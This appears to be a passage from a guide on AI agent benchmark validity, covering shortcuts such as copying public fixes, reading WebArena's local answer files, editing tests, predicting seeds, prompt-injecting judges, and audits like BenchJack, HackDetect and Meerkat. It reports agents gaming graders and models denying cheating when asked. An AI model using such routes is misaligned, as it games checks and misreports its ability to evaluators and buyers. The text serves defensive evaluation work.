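| Guessing from common answer patterns | No | Yes | Only if new tasks share the pattern | Hard to see even in a transcript | Shortcut |

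Three of these routes can involve the same browser action. An agent that types the address of a well-known public site does what most people would do, and the knowledge is useful outside the test. Knowing the `/user/` suffix helps only on sites with that pattern. Shao and colleagues mention a more serious possibility on WebArena, where the browser can open files on the local machine, some of which reveal how the task is configured. If such a file contains the stored answer, the agent can read it without visiting the cloned site. The agent would still use an ordinary `goto`, so a reader has to check what it opened as well as how it got there.

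Whether an agent may legitimately read a commit depends on when the commit was made. To build a repair task, testers often take a real project and return it to the state it was in just before its programmers fixed a bug. If the copy still contains the project's later history, it also contains the fix. Ludwig and colleagues allow agents to read the starting commit and everything before it, but they count a search for later commits as an attempted exploit. This distinction is sensible because programmers read old commits to learn why the code looks as it does, but on a real job the commit that fixes the bug doesn't exist yet. According to NIST, users of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of repair tasks, found agents getting information from later commits.

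Guessing is harder to classify because experienced workers also rely on patterns. A technician who first checks the most common cause of a fault is using knowledge of the field. A pattern in a benchmark, however, may exist only because of how its authors wrote the tasks. In WebArena, for example, the correct answer to an impossible task is "N/A", so an agent could earn points by answering "N/A" whenever a request looks odd, without checking whether it is possible. This advantage would disappear on a test in which most odd requests could be carried out. If the same pattern held in the agent's eventual job, the answer would still be a guess, though it would have some value there.

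### The published sorting network

A sorting network is a list of comparators applied in the same order to every input. Each comparator compares the values at two positions in a sequence and swaps them if they are in the wrong order. A correct network sorts every possible input, and one with fewer comparators does so in fewer operations.

*AutoLab* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) has 36 tasks in which an agent starts with a correct but inefficient solution and has several hours to improve it. In one task, the agent must produce a network that sorts 16 inputs with as few comparators as possible. The starting network has 80 comparators and the reference solution has 60. The agent can check a candidate by running it on all 65,536 sequences of 16 zeros and ones, because a network that sorts all of these will sort any values.

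Shao and colleagues report that an agent submitted a published network with 60 comparators and received the full reward of 1.0. The transcript showed no sign that the agent had searched for a network itself. They define the intended ability as searching for a small network, and conclude that the score was misleading because the agent had shown only that it could reproduce a known answer.

Xu and colleagues' description of the task makes this less clear. They write that an agent can get below the starting size either by reproducing the best layouts in the literature or by searching carefully. They also place the task in the easier of their two difficulty tiers, which is for classic problems with well-known techniques. An agent that reproduces a published network has therefore used a method they named. It has also done what a sensible engineer would do, since there is little reason to spend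 hours searching for something already in print.

AutoLab's broader purpose supports Shao and colleagues. Xu and colleagues present it as a test of long projects in which an agent repeatedly tries something, measures the result and improves on it, and they say that tasks must demand this kind of work, not a single-shot solution. Writing down a known network is a single-shot solution, but the point it earns still goes into an average that readers will take as evidence of persistence and experimentation.

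The scoring makes the two routes even harder to tell apart. The reward that Shao and colleagues report fits AutoLab's linear scale, on which a network with m comparators would score (80 − m) / (80 − 60), capped at 1. A network of 70 comparators would score 0.5, while networks of 60 and 59 would both score 1.

That matters because 60 may not be the true minimum. Xu and colleagues call it "known-optimal", but Dobbelaere's *Smallest and fastest sorting networks for a given number of inputs* lists it only as the smallest known size and says the minimum could be anywhere from 57 to 60. M. W. Green designed a network of size 60 by hand in 1969. An agent that broke this record by searching for a smaller network would score no higher than one that copied the published answer.

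Changing the number of inputs might not stop an agent from looking up or recalling the answer either. Dobbelaere prints networks for every size up to 32 inputs, so the same list could answer many variants of the task. The score supports the claim that an agent can supply the best known network, but not that it can discover one, which is the claim AutoLab's overall score depends on.

### Whether a remembered answer counts

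An agent can also copy a solution from memory, if the model saw it in training. Ludwig and colleagues count this as an exploit when the agent acts on the memory, for instance by writing the remembered code into a file, but not when it only thinks about what the project's programmers might have done. They consider the exploit successful only if the remembered material plausibly helped, for example by ending up in the submitted repair.

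Shao and colleagues, by contrast, did not count memorised answers as copying. They checked their audit method on a sample of transcripts from Frontier Science, a benchmark of research questions, and looked for answers that agents had copied from the source papers. In three transcripts, the agent gave memorised answers without using any tools, and Shao and colleagues labelled these "out of scope".

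This may be because an exposure, in their framework, is something the test puts within the agent's reach, such as a readable file or a public solution, whereas a memory is already in the model when the run begins. Their audit also requires evidence of what the agent did, and a remembered answer may leave none. They still list memorisation as the main risk in tests with fixed questions and recommend other checks for it, including replacing the questions.

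Ludwig and colleagues have the better argument about what the score means. Suppose one agent downloads the fix for a bug and another writes the same lines from memory. Neither has diagnosed the bug, and downloading or remembering a fix would not help with a bug that no one has fixed before. If what matters is the effect on the measurement, as Shao and colleagues argue, the two scores are equally misleading.

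They counted the sorting network as a positive case because the solution was public and well known, which also fits poorly with the exclusion. Their account of that run does not mention a download or a web search, so the agent may well have produced the network from memory.

One objection to Ludwig and colleagues is that everything a model can do comes from its training. A model that recognises a common type of bug because it has seen thousands of examples is also using memory, and that is surely part of being good at repairing software. It helps to ask whether a route would work on a new task. Knowing that programs often fail when two processes change the same data will help an agent in many projects, while remembering the exact lines that fixed one bug will help only with that bug. Some cases will fall in between, such as remembering the general design of a fix but not its code, and Ludwig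 and colleagues' rule does not settle all of them.

A more practical problem is telling whether an agent remembered something. Ludwig and colleagues use three language models as judges to search the agent's reasoning for statements such as a claim to remember the current version of a file. The judges may miss an agent that writes the same code from memory without saying so. An agent may also wrongly claim to remember a file, in which case it made up part of the code. A comparison between two models could therefore depend on how openly each one describes its reasoning.

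The judges disagreed most when agents had no network access, and in the worst conditions they split on whether an exploit had succeeded in about a quarter of the runs. Ludwig and colleagues attribute this partly to the difficulty of telling whether an agent was reproducing remembered code. Treating a remembered answer as a shortcut makes sense, but a transcript with no sign of remembering is weak evidence that the agent worked the answer out.

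Instructions can also make remembering a form of cheating. Ludwig and colleagues' stricter prompt prohibits agents from recalling or reproducing the project's later code from their training data. It is much less clear how an agent could obey this rule than a ban on downloads, especially if it does not recognise where an idea came from. Breaking the rule is therefore poor evidence of bad faith, even when it inflates the score.

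### Intent and responsibility

A reader can answer all four questions without knowing what the agent was trying to do. NIST also does not consider whether a model understood, or should have understood, that a solution went against the purpose of the task. Shao and colleagues record how far an agent engaged with an exposure, from not at all to building a mechanism to exploit it, but they keep this separate from whether the score is misleading. A score can be misleading even when the agent exploited nothing, as with the agent that got full marks for a summary it never wrote.

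Ludwig and colleagues do consider intent in a few places. Their judges allow an agent to list a project's branches and version labels unless its reasoning shows that it is looking for the solution. But any attempt to reach the later code counts against the agent, even if its stated aim is only to check its own work. This rule is reasonable for a measurement, because an agent that compares its work with the correct solution can fix its mistakes before submitting.

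Asking an agent is not a reliable way to establish its intent. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, found that models did not consistently admit attempted cheating when asked, and that they described it as wrong less than half the time. Even when they acknowledged the action, they often said it was allowed, which AISI thinks may sometimes have been a genuine misunderstanding. The people who built or tested an agent therefore have to disclose how it reached its result, since the agent may leave that out.

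Kapoor and colleagues argue that benchmark designers, not agent developers, should be responsible for preventing shortcuts, because designing a test without shortcuts is much easier than checking every agent for them. One fix to the test also applies to every agent tested afterwards. Shao and colleagues add that a test is not valid just because current agents happen to ignore an available shortcut, as several did in their audit of AutoLab.

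This argument is persuasive, but it makes the designers' job sound easier than it is. Xu and colleagues hid the final test data, gave a score of zero for changes to protected files and had another agent look for shortcuts before they released AutoLab. Shao and colleagues still found shortcuts open in two thirds of the tasks. Designers should fix the shortcuts they learn about, as Xu and colleagues say they do, but they can't be expected to foresee every one.

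Agent developers know better than benchmark designers what they have built into their agents. SteP's developers wrote its rule for user profiles, which WebArena's designers could not have foreseen. Kapoor and colleagues do not blame SteP's developers, since the rule suited the developers' purpose. The developers also published their prompts, which took little effort and made it much easier for readers to work out what the score meant. A developer who advertises a benchmark score as evidence of general skill while keeping such rules private has misled buyers, even if the benchmark's designers should have prevented the shortcut.

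Leaving the matter to the agents would also make comparisons between them unfair. NIST points out that when a loophole stays open, a model that follows the intent of the instructions can score lower than one that exploits the loophole. A buyer who compares only their scores would then choose the model that took the shortcut.

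## Inspecting a benchmark for open routes before any agent runs

Benchmark designers can only close shortcuts they know about, and if they wait for agents to find them, they will publish some unearned scores first. A tester can do much of the search without a capable agent, by reading the tasks, files and grading code, then running simple programs with no useful ability to see whether they score any points. Buyers can do the same with any benchmark whose code is public.

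### Five sources of exposure

An exposure is any information or control that the test gives the agent access to and that can raise the score, although the designers intended the agent to do without it. Shao and colleagues distinguish five sources of exposure by where they enter the test, and a tester can ask a question about each.

A reviewer can check whether a task's answer is already public. Shao and colleagues call this kind of exposure an answer source. Examples are a bug report that links to its own fix and a classic problem with a well-known best solution, such as the sorting network. The fix for the Open Library task was easy to trace because the task's identifier contained the hash of the public commit that the designers had built the task from.

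Hidden state is material that the designers meant to withhold, such as test labels or corrected code. The tester should check whether the agent can read any of it, including settings that give away part of the problem. In a clustering task, for example, the agent has to sort data into natural groups. Finding the number of groups may be part of the difficulty, and a settings file that lists the true number would remove that part.

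Many tests use a program to generate their tasks, so the tester should also ask whether an agent could predict the hidden part from how that program works. Shao and colleagues constructed a case in which a method had to choose repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs. The test used a random-number generator, which produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same number, called its seed. The agent's method worked out the seed from the first round and then picked the best option every time, without having to learn from the payoffs. Shao and colleagues call this source the generation mechanism.

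Interaction feedback is what the agent learns from the responses to its attempts. Some feedback is a normal part of the work. On MLS-Bench, for example, Shao and colleagues let agents run the supplied evaluator and use the scores it displays to improve their methods. Feedback becomes an exposure when the agent can infer hidden answers from it, as the EdgeBench agent did over more than 400 submissions. The tester should check how much each response reveals and how many attempts the agent gets.

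The last source to check is the evaluation pipeline, which may give credit for work the agent has not done. An agent may be able to alter or bypass the grader. The grader may also be wrong, as when it gave full marks for the unwritten book summary.

Shao and colleagues found that public answers were a common exposure and comparatively easy to detect. Predictable generation and faults in the evaluation pipeline were rarer but harder to detect, because the submitted work can look competent. For example, the method that worked out the seed opened no private files. A reviewer has a better chance of noticing such a problem by reading the generator's code before the run than by reading only the submission afterwards.

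WebArena has problems on four of the five questions. The tasks and their reference answers are public. The answers are also in files that the agent's browser may be able to open. The tasks follow templates, and the answer to every impossible task is "N/A". Some graders accept any response that contains the reference answer. Only interaction feedback looks safe, because the agent sees web pages during the run but no scores.

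### Agents that should score nothing

A trivial baseline is the score of an agent that cannot do the task. The agent might do nothing, return an empty answer, guess, or output everything it can find. Any score it gets above the expected floor points to a fault in the test.

The floor depends on the agent and the tasks. An agent that does nothing should score zero. If task i has kᵢ equally likely answers, a guesser should average (1/n) × Σ 1/kᵢ over n tasks. On 100 questions with four options each, that is 25%, and a guesser would score 34% or higher by luck only about 3% of the time. A score of 40% would therefore suggest that the guesser is benefiting from a pattern in the answers.

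Zhu and colleagues included trivial baselines in their Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which they based on their own experience, previously reported faults and 17 agent benchmarks used by leading AI developers. The team's summary, *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken*, describes the checklist as 43 items covering task validity, outcome validity and how the designers report known faults.

The empty agent that passed 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks also passed 6% of its retail tasks. Both figures match the share of tasks that are deliberately impossible. The grader for these tasks mainly checks that the agent left the database unchanged, so it cannot distinguish an agent that understood the rules and refused from one that did nothing. Zhu and colleagues also tried an agent that outputs the entire database. It passed a few more tasks because their graders only check for text from the database, which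 raised the scores to 40% on airline tasks and 9.6% on retail tasks.

The agent built on GPT-4o scored 35% on the airline tasks. Kang (2025), in *AI Agent Benchmarks Are Broken*, a talk about the same research, reports that the empty agent also beat OpenAI's o3-mini. A model with some ability can still score below the empty agent, because it can pass some of the possible tasks but lose points on the impossible ones by changing bookings it should have left alone. The list of tasks that the empty agent passes is therefore more useful than its total score, because it shows which points require no ability.

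On WebArena, an agent that does nothing passes 4.4% of tasks. The language model that grades some answers accepts an empty reply when the reference is "N/A". It also makes mistakes on full answers, such as marking a travel time of "45 + 8 minutes" correct when the reference was 63 minutes. Zhu and colleagues estimate that WebArena's faulty judging and loose text matching raise scores by 1.4 to 5.2 percentage points. That is too little to explain SteP's lead over earlier agents, but it could change the order of two agents with similar scores.

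Zhu and colleagues found larger errors by examining the graders and testing what they would accept:

- On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, an agent could overwrite the tests that grade it. This would give a score of 100% with no job done.
- KernelBench tests code for graphics processors on random inputs, but it varies only the values and not the shape or memory layout of the data. More thorough tests showed that it had overstated the share of correct programs by 31 percentage points.
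- CVE-Bench, a security benchmark that some of the same researchers had built, gave credit for one kind of database attack if a certain command appeared in a log, whether or not the command had run. This raised scores by 32.5 points.
- OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop computer tasks, had the opposite problem. Some of its graders relied on details of live websites, and changes to the sites had broken 13 of the 46 tasks in the section on the Chrome browser. The score of one leading agent on that section was 28 points too low.

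The OSWorld case shows that drift can break a grader as well as an agent. An empty agent would not reveal this because it is supposed to fail, so the checklist also recommends an automatic solver that carries out a known correct solution to every task. If the solver fails, either the task or the grader is broken.

Seven of the ten benchmarks that the team assessed contained shortcuts or impossible tasks, and seven had faults in how they graded results. Nine did not report the score of any trivial agent, although running one usually costs very little. The exception was GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, whose designers reported how well a search engine did.

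However, trivial agents only find points that require no ability. An agent that does nothing would never use SteP's `/user/` rule, which helps only an agent that can already read the task and operate a browser. To find a shortcut that replaces part of the intended ability, a tester can remove that part and see how much of the score remains. WebArena-Pro did this by removing the tools for listening and watching.

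### BenchJack: coding agents as auditors

Human reviewers can miss an open route even with a checklist. Zhu and colleagues judged that agents on WebArena could not access the answer files, and found no vulnerabilities in SWE-bench Verified or MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning competitions. Less than a year later, *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reported near-perfect scores on all three without solving any tasks.

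They used BenchJack, a system that directs a coding agent to inspect a benchmark and then try to beat it. The coding agent in their experiments was Anthropic's Claude Code. An audit has three stages:

1. In reconnaissance, the coding agent reads the benchmark's code and maps how a task becomes a score. It lists every task, finds the grader and notes each point where the output of a tested agent reaches the grader.
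2. In the flaw scan, it looks for eight classes of flaw. For each flaw, it records the location, the affected tasks and the severity. Ordinary code-scanning tools help it find known dangerous patterns, but they often miss errors of logic.
3. In exploit construction, it builds a stand-in for a tested agent that tries to score as high as possible without doing the tasks. It runs the stand-in through the benchmark's official procedure, examines the tasks that still fail, and tries again.

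The last stage produces a score from the official procedure, which anyone can check. This makes the audit more convincing than a list of suspected faults, since an auditor can misread code. Under Wang and colleagues' rules, the stand-in may not change the benchmark before the run, and it may use only the information and actions available to a tested agent during the run.

The eight classes come from a review of reported incidents. The examples below are from BenchJack's audits and documentation.

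| Class of flaw | What is wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation failure | The agent and the grader share an environment, so the agent's changes can affect grading | Terminal-Bench runs its tests in the container where the agent worked |
| Answers shipped with the test | The agent can reach the reference answers | NetArena's public code repository contains 5,000 questions with their answers |
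| Remote code execution | The grader runs text from the agent as program code | AgentBench's database tasks |
| Prompt injection of a judge | A judging model may follow instructions in the agent's answer | WebArena's language-model judge |
| Weak string matching | The grader looks for a short text and ignores everything around it | WebArena can accept a long list of possible answers |
| Evaluation logic gaps | The grader skips a check or gives credit by default | FieldWorkArena checks that the agent replied, but not what it wrote |
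| Trusting untrusted output | The grader relies on results that the agent could have forged | SWE-bench Verified trusts test results that submitted code can alter |
| Excessive permissions | The agent has powers that the task does not need | AgentBench's database tasks run with full administrator rights |

Most of these classes concern the evaluation pipeline. None specifically covers predictable task generation or revealing feedback, so a tester should use this list alongside Shao and colleagues' five sources. Most of the exploits would count as cheating rather than shortcuts, since they involve tampering with the grader or reading the answer key.

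Wang and colleagues audited ten benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Field | Tasks | Tasks credited without being solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Software repair | 500 | 500 |
| SWE-bench Pro | Software repair | 731 | 731 |
| FrontierSWE | Long programming projects | 17 | 17 |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line work | 89 | All |
| OSWorld | Desktop computing | 369 | 369 |
| WebArena | Web browsing | 812 | 812 |
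| NetArena | Computer networks | 5,030 | 5,000 |
| MLE-bench | Machine learning | 75 | 74 |
| SkillsBench | Coding skills | 88 | 79 |
| AgentBench | Mixed tasks | 903 | 300 |

Wang and colleagues describe the results on nine of the ten benchmarks as near-perfect. SkillsBench had the lowest score of the nine, but its nine misses came from technical problems loading the test environments. The tenth, AgentBench, was less vulnerable because it combines several kinds of task with different graders. The exploit worked on every task in its database section and on none in the other sections.

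BenchJack reported 219 separate flaws. This count is a poor measure of how easily an agent could inflate its score, because most of the flaws affect either a single task or a whole benchmark. Dozens of faults in individual tasks may barely change the total score. Isolation failures were relatively few but among the most damaging, because one shared container can expose every task. Some of the 219 flaws were not used in any exploit, and the evidence for those is mainly the coding agent's reading of the code.

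Wang and colleagues turned the eight classes into a checklist of 30 questions for designers. Like Zhu and colleagues, they recommend running an agent that gives empty responses, and they treat any task where it scores above zero as faulty. They also advise designers to ask, about everything the grader reads, "what if the agent controlled this?" A reviewer who asks this about SWE-bench Verified's test results would probably notice that the submitted code can change them.

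### WebArena's local answer files

WebArena needs a configuration file on the tester's machine for each task, containing the instruction, the type of grader and the reference answer. The agent's browser can open local files, including these.

WebArena agents can access files through `goto`, the browser action that SteP used for its address rule. Zhu and colleagues' review could miss this because WebArena does not give the agent a command line or a file manager, which naturally suggests that the agent has no access to files.

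BenchJack's exploit received credit on all 812 tasks, but it needed more than the answer files to do so. WebArena grades 335 tasks (41%) only by matching text, so a copied answer is enough to pass them. An agent could also use the files to pass tasks that require it to end on a particular page. For tasks that require particular content on a site, the exploit used a substitute site that displayed the content the grader expected. For answers that a language model grades, the researchers' program replaced both the agent and the judge and approved its own answers.

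An ordinary agent would not control the judge or be able to swap the site, so this part of the exploit seems to break the rule that a stand-in may do only what a tested agent could do. A real agent might be able to influence the judge by putting instructions in its answer, though less reliably. The result is good evidence that an agent could read WebArena's answers, but weaker evidence that an agent working alone could score 100%.

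### What a successful exploit proves

The BenchJack paper followed a demonstration by members of the same team at the University of California, Berkeley. Buntz (2026) reports in *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* that their exploit agent scored 100% on five benchmarks, roughly 100% on a sixth, about 98% on GAIA and 73% on OSWorld without solving any tasks.

Two commenters on Hacker News raised objections in the discussion of *How We Broke Top AI Agent Benchmarks*, a post by Anon84. One pointed out that if FieldWorkArena really accepted any reply, almost every agent on its leaderboard would have a near-perfect score, and they do not. The commenter concluded that the team had probably found a fault in published code that nobody used for real scores, which showed only that "unused code is often buggy". The other was not surprised that an agent could falsify its score if it controlled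 the computer that recorded it, and wanted to know whether agents do so without a researcher's help.

Buntz reports that the Berkeley team had argued in the post that the problem was a failure to isolate agents from graders, which goes deeper than simple bugs in scoring code. Each side is right about some cases. A grader that never reads the reply, or that runs the agent's text as code, has an ordinary software fault that a programmer could fix in a few lines. Running the agent and the grader in the same container is a design decision, and when Wang and colleagues patched benchmarks built this way, BenchJack usually found another way to exploit them.

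For someone judging a score, whether the flawed code produced it matters more than whether the flaw is a bug or a design decision. The objection about FieldWorkArena is good because it is based on comparing the alleged flaw with actual results. A buyer can make the same comparison by asking which version of the grader the developer ran and whether the agent could reach the relevant files or settings.

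The second objection identifies the main limit of this evidence, which is that BenchJack reads the grader's code before it designs an exploit. Wang and colleagues call this approach "clairvoyant". A tested agent normally receives only the task and its tools. On WebArena, it would have to suspect that the answers were on the local machine and work out where. The exploits prove that a route exists for someone who knows how the grader works, but not that ordinary agents take it. As Shao and colleagues note, an exposed file does not invalidate a run in which the agent never uses it. An exploit that scores 100% on SWE-bench Verified is therefore no reason to treat every published score on it as worthless.

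Agents may still learn how the graders work, however. The code of these benchmarks is public, so a model may have seen it in training. A third commenter on Hacker News added that research on such exploits will also end up in training data and could teach later models how to game the tests. Some routes require no knowledge of the grader. An agent searching a project's history for useful information may find the fix by accident.

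Tasks that an audit fails to break may still be exploitable. The Berkeley team's exploit obtained credit for 73% of OSWorld in April 2026, and BenchJack's exploit, published in a paper the following month, covered all 369 tasks.

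## Reading transcripts to see how a score was earned

BenchJack's exploits show that an agent could get credit it hasn't earned, but not that any agent has done so. To find that out, a tester has to read the transcripts of the runs behind the score. The UK AI Security Institute analysed 6,390 transcripts from its own safety tests, many dozens of pages long. The problems it found included refusals and faulty tool use, which can make a capable agent look weak. Because there is so much to read, testers now usually have language models read the transcripts first, and people check what the models flag.

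### From a run to a verdict

Shao and colleagues describe a procedure called HackDetect for deciding whether a shortcut produced a score. It needs the transcript, the task specification, the submission and the grader record. The specification states what the agent had to do, which resources it could use, what it was not supposed to have and how the grader works. The submission is the answer, code or file sent to the grader, and the grader record contains the score and any message from the grader.

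HackDetect first filters the transcript for events that may show a shortcut, such as the opening of a private file. The filter deliberately flags too many events and gives no verdicts. A language model then judges the flagged events one at a time. It can open parts of the saved records, but it cannot run commands, go online or change the score. It must cite the exact events and lines that support its verdict, and HackDetect rejects any citation that isn't in the records, to guard against made-up evidence.

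The second step is necessary because the filter raises false alarms. In the Ansible repair, where the agent found the corrected code in its own container, the filter also flagged the agent's use of an environment variable (a setting that programs can read). The judge dismissed this flag because the agent had used the variable in a script it wrote to check its own work.

### Exposure, use and credit

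The judge has to establish three things before it calls a score misleading: that the test exposed a shortcut to credit through one of the five sources described earlier, that the agent used it, and that the grader gave credit for the result.

Suppose an agent on MLS-Bench opens a file of held-out data and then submits a method that doesn't use it. Shao and colleagues included runs like this to check that their detector did not flag them. The points in such a run come from the agent's own method, so a reviewer who searched only for access to private files would wrongly reject the score.

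This rule could miss an agent that saw the held-out data and chose its method accordingly without copying anything into its code. Shao and colleagues' verdict in such a case is best read as "no effect shown", not as proof that the file had no effect. Ludwig and colleagues count any attempt to reach a project's later code, which avoids this uncertainty but includes attempts that changed nothing.

CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at NIST, searched its old transcripts and found many more attempts to solve tasks in unintended ways than successes. Failed attempts are evidence of how agents behave, but only successful ones can raise a score. On Cybench, a set of hacking exercises in which the agent must find a secret string called a flag, all 14 models in one comparison tried to guess a flag at least once, and no guess was right. On SWE-bench Verified, some agents edited the tests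 that would grade them, but the scoring system restores those files before grading. Claude Opus 4 looked at later commits in some projects' histories but never found the fix for the bug it was working on.

The table applies the three links to five kinds of run.

| Run | Route exposed? | Agent used it? | Result credited? | Verdict on the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the public fix for Open Library | Yes | Yes | Yes | Misleading |
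| Opening held-out data on MLS-Bench, then submitting an independent method | Yes | Not in the submission | Yes, for the agent's own method | Not shown to be misleading |
| Writing a genuine program on AutoLab while the expected results sat in a test folder | Yes | No | Yes, for the agent's own program | Not misleading |
| Editing the tests on SWE-bench Verified | No, the grader restores them | Tried to | No | Not inflated |
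| Submitting no summary of a book chapter | Yes, through a faulty grader | No | Yes | Misleading |

The missing summary is an exception to the three-link rule because the fault lay entirely in the grader.

### What the Holistic Agent Leaderboard found

For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) carried out 21,730 runs of nine models on nine benchmarks, at a cost of about $40,000. Kapoor and Stroebl also led *AI Agents That Matter*, and this project let them look for shortcuts in practice. The team used Docent, a tool in which language models search transcripts for behaviour that the user describes in ordinary language. They applied it to 1,634 transcripts from three of the benchmarks: AssistantBench (finding information on the web), SciCode (programming scientific algorithms) and CORE-Bench (reproducing published research).

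In eight AssistantBench runs, the agent found the published answer, either in a copy of the benchmark's data on the file-sharing site Hugging Face or in a research paper online. Some agents raised their accuracy by guessing from common patterns instead of doing the required search. On SciCode and CORE-Bench, several agents wrote "plausible" solutions directly into their code to pass the tests.

Eight runs are about 0.5% of the 1,634, but all eight came from AssistantBench, so the rate on that benchmark was higher. The true number may also be larger, because Kapoor and colleagues sampled only transcripts that Docent had flagged, which can reveal false alarms but not cases that Docent missed.

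The most serious problem they found with Docent was in a scaffold from the official code for τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark. The scaffold's prompt contains worked examples, and some of these were items from the test. The team had already spent $1,000 on runs with this scaffold and had to discard all the results. The models had only read the prompt they were given, so a search for suspicious actions could easily have missed the problem.

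The transcripts also gave reasons to distrust low scores. AssistantBench tells agents not to guess, and Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes withheld a correct answer because it wasn't sure it had enough evidence. In roughly 40% of failed tasks on the three benchmarks, the agent had run into an obstacle such as a crashing browser or a missing file. Kapoor and colleagues could not tell how many of those tasks the agents would otherwise have completed, because finding out would have required restarting each run from the point of failure with the obstacle removed.

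### How common misleading scores are

Shao and colleagues applied HackDetect to 2,385 transcripts from 15 benchmarks. Most of the agents used Claude Opus 4.8, and the judge was usually GPT-5.5. The share of transcripts with a finding ranged from 0% to 67.0%, but the figures measure different things.

| Benchmark | Transcripts | With a finding | Which transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Science | 494 | 331 (67.0%) | Passing runs only |
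| AutoLab | 36 | 24 (66.7%) | One per task, counting exposed routes even if unused |
| SWE-bench Verified | 106 | 23 (21.7%) | Preselected as suspicious |
| SWE-bench Pro | 130 | 14 (10.8%) | Preselected as suspicious |
| FrontierSWE | 42 | 4 (9.5%) | Not preselected |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 85 | 8 (9.4%) | Preselected as suspicious |
| NL2Repo-Bench | 104 | 9 (8.7%) | Not preselected |
| Terminal-Bench | 52 | 4 (7.7%) | Preselected as suspicious |
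| WildClawBench | 105 | 6 (5.7%) | Preselected as suspicious |
| DeepSWE | 111 | 5 (4.5%) | Not preselected |
| Hy-BrowseComp Pro | 300 | 3 (1.0%) | Not preselected |
| MLS-Bench Lite and four internal test sets | 820 | 0 | Not preselected |

The Frontier Science figure is the share of passes that were misleading. GPT-5.5 and Kimi-k2.6 made 480 attempts each, and 494 of the 960 attempts passed. In most of the 331 passes flagged as misleading, the agent had found the paper behind the question and copied its solution. The flagged passes were 67% of all passes, which is the relevant figure for deciding how far to trust a pass. They were 34% of all attempts, which is how often the agents gained credit this way.

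The rate was 65.0% for GPT-5.5 and 69.7% for Kimi-k2.6, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Such similar rates in models from different developers suggest that the problem is mainly with the test, which leaves the source papers accessible.

AutoLab's 66.7% is almost the same figure, but it is the share of tasks with an exposed shortcut, and some agents did the work anyway. In one task, the agent had to write a fast program for matching the records in two tables. The expected number of matches was stored in a test folder, so the program could have returned that number without matching anything. The agent wrote a real matching program and never read the stored value. In another task, the test ran a sorting program five times on the same numbers. The program could have saved its first result and reused it, but the agent wrote a real sorting program. The 66.7% is therefore a reason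 to repair AutoLab, but it doesn't measure how many of its scores were unearned.

For the five preselected groups, the rates apply only to transcripts that already looked suspicious. The 21.7% for SWE-bench Verified therefore doesn't mean that agents copied a fifth of their repairs on that benchmark. The rates are also hard to compare because the audits differed in how they set up the judge and how people reviewed its verdicts.

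### How far to trust the detector

Shao and colleagues labelled 53 Frontier Science transcripts by hand and found that the agent had copied from the source in 38. The detector HackDetect flagged 29 of these, so its recall (the share of real cases that it flags) was 29/38, or 0.76. It also flagged two transcripts in which the agent had worked out the answer itself, so its precision (the share of its flags that are correct) was 29/31, or 0.94.

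Because the detector missed more copied answers than it wrongly flagged, the 67.0% is probably too low. If the same precision and recall held for all 494 passes, the number of copied answers would be about 331 × 0.94 / 0.76, or just over 400, which is 82% of the passes. The estimate is rough because it relies on only 53 transcripts.

HackDetect's precision of 0.94 would fall on a benchmark where copying is rare. It wrongly flagged two of the 12 genuine solutions, or 17%. At that rate, on a benchmark with 1,000 runs, 10 of them copied, it would raise about 165 false alarms and find about eight real cases. Its false alarm rate elsewhere seems much lower, since it flagged none of the 820 transcripts in the table's last row. It also agreed with all 21 human labels on a sample from MLS-Bench. But Shao and colleagues tested its accuracy on only these two benchmarks, so where it flagged nothing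 on another, it may have missed some cases.

### Audits by CAISI and the Meerkat team

CAISI's audit found much lower rates. Hamin and Edelman report that agents succeeded by cheating, which NIST defines broadly, in at least 0.3% of runs on Cybench and about the same share on SWE-bench Verified. On an internal version of CVE-Bench, the rate was 4.8%. CVE-Bench had only 15 tasks, and several models found the same loopholes in some of them.

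These figures are minimums, because people confirmed every reported success but the search may have missed others. They also cover all runs, including failed ones, and mostly older models. Only o3 and GPT-5, two of the more recent and capable models in the audit, solved Cybench tasks by finding solutions online.

CAISI does not rely on spot checks because these rates are so low. A behaviour that occurs in 0.3% of runs would be absent from a random sample of 100 transcripts about three times out of four. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends starting with "overzealous" model reviewers, such as ones that flag every internet search, and then having people remove the false alarms. CAISI combines the verdicts of several models and treats disagreements as a sign that its definition of cheating needs refining. Its reviewers became considerably more reliable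 when they also received the intended solution, because without it a model can mistake a legitimate solution for a trick. CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* describes a later guide to building such tools, which CAISI wrote with the UK AI Security Institute and other evaluators.

In *Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces*, Stein, Brown and colleagues describe Meerkat, a system that groups similar transcripts and then has an agent search the groups, so that it can compare runs instead of judging each one alone. They used it on 464 successful Cybench runs by 19 models and found cheating in 16 of the runs (3.4%). In one, the model worked on a cryptographic puzzle for about 20 turns without success. It then searched for a published solution to that puzzle, downloaded the code, ran it and submitted the flag.

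Stein and colleagues describe this as about four times as many cases as earlier audits had found, and CAISI did report four cases on Cybench. This does not show that Meerkat is four times as sensitive, because the two audits covered different runs and some of the models in the Meerkat audit, such as GPT-5.4, were newer. The percentages are even less comparable, because Stein and colleagues divided by successful runs and CAISI divided by all runs.

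Their most consequential finding was about Terminal-Bench 2.0, where the scaffold ForgeCode held first place with 81.8%. ForgeCode loaded a file of project guidelines into the agent's prompt, which was not part of the benchmark. On one task, the agent had to name the best model on a past leaderboard. The file contained the expected answer and a note that an earlier run had failed by giving a different one. The agent did some research, then adopted the answer from the file and checked it against the same file.

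On a second task, the agent was supposed to work out from data which variables influence which. In all five passing runs, it wrote down the correct structure without analysing the data, and its first action referred to "the known correct DAG from guidelines" (a DAG is a diagram of such influences). The evidence is indirect, because the transcripts do not show the file's text for this task, but it is convincing because the agent did the same thing in all five runs.

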